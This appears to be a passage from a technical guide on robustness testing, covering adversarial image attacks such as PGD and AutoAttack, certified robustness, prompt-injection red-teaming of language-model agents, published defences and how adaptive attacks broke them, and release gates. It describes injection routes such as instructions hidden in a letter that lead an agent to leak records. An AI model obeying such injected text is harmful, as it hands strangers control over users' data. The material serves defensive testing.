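The limit ε sets how large the change may be. Many studies measure size with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other studies use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many.

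Nobody can try every permitted change. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with 17 choices for each there are 17^3072 combinations. The usual shortcut is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack models and to train them. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the limit.
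2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong.

Each round computes x′ = Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and the gradient is always positive. The value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

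PGD can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but not the best overall, so testers often restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and reached very similar losses each time. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This held up fairly well for their own models, but later tests showed that it did not hold for many others.

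### With and without the weights

PGD needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, so it is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker, who can only query the model, has two main options. They can train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the altered images also fool the real one. Or they can make random changes, query the model after each, and keep those that lower the correct label's score.

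Mądry and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks and tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. All the attacks below could change each colour value by at most 8.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The weights | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The weights | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The weights | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy of the model | 64.2% |
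| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

A tester who tried only the attack in the last row would think the model was almost immune. The vendor of the hospital's X-ray model should therefore run white-box tests even if it keeps the weights secret. An intruder might steal the weights, and if the vendor fine-tuned a public base model, anyone can use that base to build a good substitute.

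### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. If a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, and 610 of those correctly after it, its robust accuracy is 61%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 940 / 1,000 | 94% |
| Robust accuracy | 610 / 1,000 | 61% |
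| Attack success rate, among images the model first got right | 330 / 940 | 35% |

The 60 images that the model got wrong before the attack count against robust accuracy, because the attacker can succeed on them without changing anything. The last two results don't add up to 100% because they have different denominators, so a test report should always give the denominator. Because of chance, the robust accuracy on a much larger set of similar images could easily be three percentage points higher or lower than on these 1,000.

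The 610 images are those on which this attack failed, and another attack might succeed on some of them. Suppose the team runs a second, weaker attack that fools the model on 300 images, including 270 on which the first attack had already succeeded. The other 30 reduce the number of images that survive both attacks to 580, so robust accuracy falls to 58%. Further attacks can't raise this figure, because an image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for these images and this ε.

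A model's accuracy under one attack can be well above its worst-case accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a model from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. A score below the threshold is therefore enough to fail a model at a release gate, but a passing score is provisional because a stronger attack could lower it.

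### Defences that hid the gradient

Many published defences have failed because they made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year, all of which were claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that an attacker could no longer use the gradient to work out how to change the input. The paper showed how to get around this.

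*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists defences that disrupt the gradient used by attacks such as PGD. Some make the gradient missing or wrong, some add randomness, and some pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For example, a defence can remove the gradient by rounding every colour value to a coarse scale. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then tests the result on the real model. Against defences that add randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

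*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that it is a warning sign when a black-box attack succeeds where white-box attacks fail. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the white-box attack is probably flawed. Researchers have turned this and similar signs into a five-point checklist. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defence can pass it and still hide its gradients.

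### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and researchers who test their own defence have little incentive to break it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone can run without tuning. The paper traces many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function. If a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers.

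AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls
- the same method with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 non-random models from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Results can vary greatly between attacks. Against one CIFAR-10 model, the first attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the second reduced it to zero.

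The k-winners-take-all defence shows how far the upper bound on robust accuracy can fall when the same model is attacked again. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, with the black-box Square Attack doing better than any of the white-box attacks. More restarts lowered it to 7.4%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack.

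RobustBench restricts which kinds of models it accepts, because no standard test is reliable for all of them. It also adds a model's accuracy under an adaptive attack when this is lower than its accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, this changed the order at the top of the CIFAR-10 list. The MeanSparse model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, just below the new leader's 73.71%.

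The table gives the best results. The results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, are from RobustBench in April 2026. The result for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *VanillaBench* uses only AutoAttack, so an adaptive attack might lower the ImageNet result.

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
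|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The defences help, and the best robust accuracy has risen from about 44% for the model by Mądry and colleagues. But the leading model fails on more than a quarter of images after changes that many people wouldn't notice. Progress seems to have stalled, since Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024.

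### Certified robustness by randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing provides one by adding different normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to each of many copies of an input such as an image. The system classifies every copy and returns the most common answer.

If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new set of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't shift far. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After a change of ℓ2 size r, the top answer still has a probability of at least

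Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

The probability of the predicted class stays above one half as long as the size of the change, r, is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), so no change smaller than this certified radius can alter the smoothed prediction. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The system has to estimate p from a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer "pneumonia", p is at least 0.90 with about 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and each prediction requires thousands of runs of the model.

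A radius of 0.64 is small. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, it allows an attacker to change one value by about 163 of 255 levels, but all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only about 3 levels each. The RobustBench attacks may change every value by 8 levels, which is a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the certified radius would be only about 1.6 even if the vote were unanimous.

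More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius would fall to about 0.52.

The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A model that labels every scan healthy would get large certified radii. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a large enough radius. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system and to changes measured by the ℓ2 norm. A rotated image may look almost the same to a person and still be far outside the radius. The certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor with a trigger larger than the radius.

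Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, certified by a different method of proof, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is just 44.73%, which would be too low to be useful in most products.

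### Choosing a realistic threat model

Small pixel changes became the standard test largely because they are easy to define and compare. They represent an attacker who can edit a digital image but must not alert a person looking at it. If nobody looks at the image, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who can alter files in the hospital's image store could also replace one patient's scan with another's, and a test that limits pixel changes does not cover that.

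| System | What an attacker might change | A more realistic limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model using a table of facts | Stated income or the amount requested, but not a verified date of birth | Only fields the applicant controls, with valid values and a cost for each change |
| Text classifier | Words, spelling or hidden characters | Edits that keep the meaning for a human reader |
| Camera that reads traffic signs | Stickers or paint on the sign | The size and position of the sticker, tested from many angles and in different light |

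Using one distance measure for all fields in a table makes little sense, because raising a stated income by €100 is easy, while changing an employment status from "unemployed" to "permanent" may require a forged contract. The test also has to keep the fields consistent, so that it doesn't produce a 25-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience, for example. In text, the attack has to choose among whole words or characters, because there is no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, and people may need to check that the meaning is still the same. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, which breaks the ℓ∞ limit, but drivers may ignore it.

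A team can start from its existing threat model and ask what each attacker can change, what resources that would take and who might notice. It should then give the test attacker at least those abilities. Language models need different test methods because their outputs are open-ended.

The limit ε must also be small enough that the alterations don't change the correct answer. Mądry and colleagues mention a study that let the attacker change each pixel by more than half its range, enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier can get such an image right. A hospital could ask radiologists to label a sample of altered scans without seeing the originals, and lower ε if they disagree with the original diagnosis.

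Testing several limits on the size of the change is also better than testing one. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model did well up to the size it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, also tests different norms, since a model that resists one kind of small change may fail against another. The draft European standard for AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on identifying relevant attacks, on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and on acceptance criteria, all of which a test report should cover anyway.

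### Adversarial training and its cost

The most successful defence so far is adversarial training. For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD on the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues write this as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images it produces. With seven steps of PGD, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The attack has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with large one-step FGSM changes, the models learned to handle those changes but still failed against PGD. Small networks sometimes gave every image the same label.

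Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training but 87.3% with adversarial training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. On this view, some patterns in the data, such as faint textures, predict the label well but are easy to alter, so a robust model has to ignore useful information. Other researchers argue that better training methods or definitions can reconcile the two goals.

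The measured loss in clean accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary models are used for comparison. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with several kinds of ordinary ones. Compared with the best ordinary model for each dataset, the average loss was 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the test. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, it was 3.5 to 17.5 points. The second comparison is fairer because the first also counts the advantages of newer designs. But about half of the matches in the second comparison are only approximate, and the averages include models from as early as 2018.

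Recent models lose much less clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is only about one point below the ordinary model's, although it needed a much larger network and 300 million extra synthetic images. An ordinary model with the same resources might be more accurate, so the true loss is probably more than one point. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, gives better evidence that part of the loss is avoidable. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the top-ranked model's, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

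For a provider, the decision also depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose normal training gives an X-ray model 94% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, while adversarial training gives 88% and 60% (all invented figures). If a share q of all scans comes from attackers, the two models make equally many mistakes when

94(1 − q) = 88(1 − q) + 60q

which gives q ≈ 9%. Below that share, the robust model makes more mistakes overall, and ordinary patients bear the cost. Attackers choose their targets, however, so one successful attack may do far more harm than an average mistake. If attacks are rare but serious, the vendor may do better to keep the more accurate model, restrict who can alter scans on their way to it, and have a radiologist read every scan.

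## How are language models and agents tested against hostile inputs?

Testers give the system hostile text and check whether it does something it must not do. The most resistant models of 2026 withstand almost all attacks that are tried only once, but attackers who can try many times still succeed in some situations. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

### What differs from testing a classifier

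A test of an X-ray classifier can limit the attacker to small changes in pixel values, up to a set limit ε. There is no obvious equivalent for a language model, because an attacker can use any words, in any language and at almost any length. Gradient-based search works well on images, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls it unreliable for language models, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

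Successful attacks are also harder to recognise. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a language model may begin with a refusal and then give half of the forbidden information, so a person or a program has to judge each answer.

The harm a hostile input can cause depends on what the system can do. A chatbot without tools can only write bad text, while an agent can also send e-mails, delete files or spend money. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (its own report on the model's tests and risks) describes injection as especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user.

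The setting also affects how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A team has to test the product it will deploy, because the model developer's figures may come from a very different setting.

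### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the hospital has an agent whose system prompt restricts it to summarising referral letters and proposing appointments. In a direct injection, a secretary tells the agent to drop the restriction and write a poem about cats, and it complies. In an indirect injection, the writer of a referral letter hides a request for the poem in the text, and the poem appears in the summary.

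When a message sent to the hospital makes the agent write a cat poem, the result is harmless, but it shows that strangers can give the agent orders. Someone could use the same route to request a patient's record.

Developers define "prompt injection" differently. Anthropic's card uses the term only for instructions hidden in material that a tool returns to the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses it for direct attacks. A reader therefore has to check which attacks each figure includes before comparing them.

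### A test campaign from start to finish

The hospital's team starts with a threat model in which the main attacker is an outsider who can send letters but can't see the system prompt or the agent's answers. They might add a second, worst-case attacker who knows the whole design.

The team then lists the forbidden outcomes, decides how to detect each one, and ranks them by severity before anyone sees a result (the entries are invented):

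| Forbidden outcome | How the test detects it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a patient's record to an outside address | A test mail server receives an invented record | Critical, blocks release |
| The agent cancels an appointment without a request from staff | A script compares the calendar before and after | High |
| The summary leaves out an allergy mentioned in the letter | A nurse or a second model compares the two texts | High |
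| The summary contains unrelated text | A second model reads the summary | Low |

Automated attackers work in a loop, which Nasr and colleagues describe in four steps: propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and update the method. In one version, a language model has five rounds to propose an attack, see the system's response and score, and try again. It does this in 32 separate sessions per case, and its weights change as it learns what works. OpenAI trained a similar attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), because its existing methods of red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, could not keep up with its models.

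Human attackers think of attacks that the programs miss. The security company Gray Swan runs a platform on which about 15,000 people attack AI models, and uses their attacks to train its automated attacker, Shade, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. A small provider can't organise testing on that scale, but it can give a few people the design documents and several days to try to break the agent.

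Testing should include whole conversations if users can talk to the system. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models. Against GPT-5.4, single-message attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases and attacks spread over a conversation in 24.7%. Against Amazon's Nova Micro, single messages succeeded more often than conversations (64.9% versus 30.9%), so neither test can replace the other.

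*The judge* decides which attempts succeeded. A script that checks the test mail server makes few mistakes, but judging a summary usually takes a person or another language model. Nasr and colleagues warn that model judges are unreliable because hostile text can mislead them too. An automated attacker that learns from the judge's scores may learn to produce text that is scored as a success without misleading the agent. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks by hand.

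A small error rate in the judge can distort the result when successes are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It flags 9 real successes and about 20 false ones, so the reported rate is 2.9% instead of 1%. Staff can remove the false alarms by reading the 29 flagged cases. They would also have to read some of the other 971 to find the missed success.

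*Repair* can mean retraining the model, but more training examples don't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the successful attacks from two automated tools, 7,132 from one and 4,282 from the other. They then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the model trained on the larger set failed on 19 tasks, and the other failed on 11. Chance could explain that difference, but the larger set gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

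The researchers attribute this result to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks, which made the set larger without adding new kinds of attack. Teams should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks. They can also fix the system around the model, for example by removing the agent's permission to send e-mail.

*Retesting* has to include the old attacks, to confirm the repair, and new ones from an attacker that was not used in making the repair. For example, half the prompts in an OpenAI jailbreak test came from an attacker the company had not used to create training data. Resistance can also fall from one model version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report of "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in two models that came after GPT-6 Astra.

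### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Many developers have tested their defences only against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

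| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the untrusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective prompt | Over 95% against all three |
| Training | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Over 90% against three filters, 71% against the fourth |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | 95% against one, and the other failed in every case |

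Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. The adaptive attack raised this to 96%. MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions from the two runs. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of this check and 95% with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

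The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, they succeeded in every case, and the automated search in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it combines the efforts of many people but tests only one program. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions live, which an outsider sending a letter to the hospital can't do.

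The experiments show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but they don't measure how often ordinary criminals would succeed. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better in their developers' tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both used attacks that Gray Swan had collected in public competitions, where entrants tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as leak private data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises Gray Swan's own published comparison of models.

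| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,130 collected attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| The same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, 1,810 collected attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| The same | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% |
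| Anthropic, coding with Shade | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic, web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | 11 of 129 scenarios |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0% in one developer's test and 27.0% in the other's, so the tests differ in difficulty or setup. Comparisons within one test are therefore safer, and the results don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

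These results don't refute Nasr and colleagues either. The collected attacks are fixed and were written against other models. In the coding test, Shade had learned to attack earlier models on the same scenarios before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. An attacker who adapted to Opus 5 itself might do better. But Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact scenario and risk detection with every attempt.

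Gray Swan is not fully independent of the companies it tests. Forbes BiH reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter is on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

The nonprofit FAR.AI also found large differences between models when it tested their resistance to jailbreaks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. It found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

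### What does a test with no successes prove?

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test of 300 attempts without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%). After such a test, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. After n attempts without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts.

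The same calculation applies to the judge. If staff read 300 randomly chosen cases that the judge did not flag and find no successful attacks, up to about 1% of all unflagged cases may still be successful attacks.

The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It rises quickly:

| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
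| 1% | 14% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends the hospital 100 letters would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit also depends on whether the team counts attempts or scenarios. With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood all ten attack attempts in each of the 129 browsing scenarios. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.2% per attempt. But attempts at the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is more cautious to count scenarios. This gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts.

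### Why real attempts are not independent

Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rate as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attempts.

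The results for Opus 5 show the same clustering. In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If these successes had been spread evenly, they would have occurred in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they occurred in only 13. In a test with graphical interfaces, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so the average would greatly understate the risk for a provider whose product resembles it.

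Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. They can practise on their own account or copy of the product, then send the hospital a single letter that already works. The hospital would see only one attempt in its logs, and limiting the number of letters per sender would not help.

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, of which 18 (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks. Of the 500 attacks that experts helped to design, 231 (46%) were universal jailbreaks. Skilled attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so an estimate of how often they find universal jailbreaks would have been far too low if it were based only on the random attacks.

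Repeating the same trick makes a test look larger than it is. If 300 attempts consist of 10 tricks with 30 rewordings each, and rewording makes no difference, the team has in effect run only 10 tests. Even if the 10 tricks were a random sample of all tricks and none worked, up to 26% of all tricks might still work. A test report should therefore list the techniques and the results for each scenario, along with the total number of attempts.

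### Should the defence rest on system design instead?

OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Many security engineers therefore argue that developers should assume the model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm.

*Limited permissions* are the simplest measure. The hospital's agent needs to read letters and propose appointments, but it doesn't need to send e-mail or open the records of patients who aren't mentioned in the letter. Without those permissions, no wording can make it leak those records. The team can test this by replacing the model with a script that attempts every forbidden action and checking that the system blocks each one. The result doesn't depend on how an attacker words the input, so it stays valid until somebody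 changes the permissions or the software.

A more thorough approach is to *separate trusted from untrusted input*. In a design called CaMeL, one model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out before seeing any outside text, such as a letter. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts such as a date from the letter. Instructions in the letter can't add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems with several agents, where messages between agents also need restrictions.

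Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Software that takes this general approach labels outside text as untrusted, passes the label to everything derived from that text, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on labelled data.

*Confirmation* means that a person approves consequential actions. OpenAI tested a version that relies on written instructions to the model about when to ask the user. In simulated office tasks, the instructions cut the share of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks used ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, so the results are better evidence about mistakes than about injection. A model under an attacker's influence might also fail to ask. Software that holds every outgoing message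 until someone approves it is safer, though people who approve hundreds of messages may stop reading them.

None of these measures guarantees that the agent's text is right. A hidden instruction could still make the agent leave an allergy out of a summary, because leaving something out requires no special permission. The hospital would have to test for this, and a doctor would still have to read the letter.

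### What do these defences cost?

CaMeL requires developers to describe the exact form of every tool's output in advance, because its program has to process that output before the model has seen it. An ordinary agent, by contrast, can read a calendar tool's output and work out what it contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that agents needed the descriptions of tool outputs to complete a reasonable share of their tasks. The paper regards writing them as a modest, one-time job, which is plausible for a hospital with five tools but less so for an assistant that connects to hundreds of services.

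The time staff spend on confirmation depends on how often the system requires it. If the hospital's agent handles 200 letters a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, approving every letter takes 50 minutes a day. If only the ten messages that leave the building need approval, it takes two and a half minutes (all figures are invented).

Filters can cost more than design measures, because they may discard the information the user needs along with the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, completed while under attack:

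| Defence | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Injection detector | 32% |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 66% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70% |

The last two defences even helped the agent complete its tasks, but Nasr and colleagues broke them more than 95% of the time. The paper notes a flaw in AgentDojo that lowers some scores. In certain tasks the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the bill it has to pay, so the agent could not complete them under any defence.

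Checking an agent's actions can preserve more of its usefulness than filtering its inputs. Help Net Security describes PIPETTE, which trains an agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. A small model with this training completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before. Under one attack, the same model with the filter PromptGuard completed 16% of users' tasks. But PIPETTE's check is learned in training rather than enforced by the software, and attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts still broke up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots.

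The hospital's agent has a narrow job, so strict permissions and a fixed plan would remove little that the staff want. A general office assistant would lose more. If a colleague e-mails to ask for last month's report, the user may want the assistant to find and attach it, which means acting on instructions that someone else wrote. A system that never follows such instructions is safer, but it leaves those tasks to the user.

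## How are the checks built into a team's daily work?

A team can place the checks at release gates along the pipeline. Fast checks run on every change, slower ones run at night, and the most resource-intensive ones run only before a release.

Suppose a company downloads an open language model, fine-tunes it on past hiring decisions and sells it as a system that ranks job applications. Recruitment is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, and the company is the provider. All figures in this example are invented, and the thresholds are illustrative, so another team would have to set its own.

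### Seven gates

| Gate | Owner | Pass condition (illustrative) | Record | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Data engineer | All hashes match, and reviewers disagree with at most 24 of 300 labels | Source, date, hashes, audit result | The batch stays in quarantine |
| Dependency update | Platform engineer | No known critical vulnerability, and new versions are at least 7 days old unless they fix a security flaw | Lock file, scan result, bill of materials | The old lock file stays in use |
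| Model intake | Security engineer | Fixed revision, safetensors only, all scripts reviewed, no backdoor trigger found | Commit hash, test results, reason for the choice | The team looks for another model |
| Training | Machine learning engineer | Every input is on the approved list | Hashes of the inputs and the new weights, settings | The job stops, and any new weights go into quarantine |
| Evaluation | A tester who did not train the model | Accuracy at most 1 point below the current version, and at most 1 success in 50 for each attack technique | Results by technique, hash of the tested weights | The model goes back for repair |
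| Release | Product manager and security engineer | The hash matches the tested version, and a rehearsed rollback takes under 15 minutes | Both approvals, version number | The current version stays in use |
| Retraining | Machine learning engineer | The new version passes all the relevant gates again, with at most 50 ratings from any one account | Comparison of the old and new versions | The current version stays in use |

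*Data intake.* A customer sends 5,000 old applications, each marked "invite" or "reject". A script compares the files with hashes that the customer sent separately and searches them for hidden text. Experienced recruiters then mark a random 300 applications without seeing the original labels. If honest recruiters disagree about 5% of applications, the company should expect about 15 disagreements. The table shows how often a limit of 24 disagreements would stop a batch.

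| Labels that someone has reversed | Expected disagreements | Chance that the batch fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | About 1% |
| 50 (1%) | 18 | About 5% |
| 500 (10%) | 42 | Over 99% |

The audit stops crude tampering but usually misses 50 reversed labels. With a limit of 18, it would detect them about 40% of the time, but it would also stop about one in six untampered batches. It would be better to add a second sample of applicants who share a college or a former employer, since an attacker who wants to favour one group has to concentrate the false labels in that group.

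Booth and colleagues recommend checking the data for poisoning, bias and a lack of variety at the same time. If nearly everyone marked "invite" went to the same college, the company has to deal with it whether the cause is an attack or an old habit of the customer's recruiters. They also recommend recording which data has no known origin.

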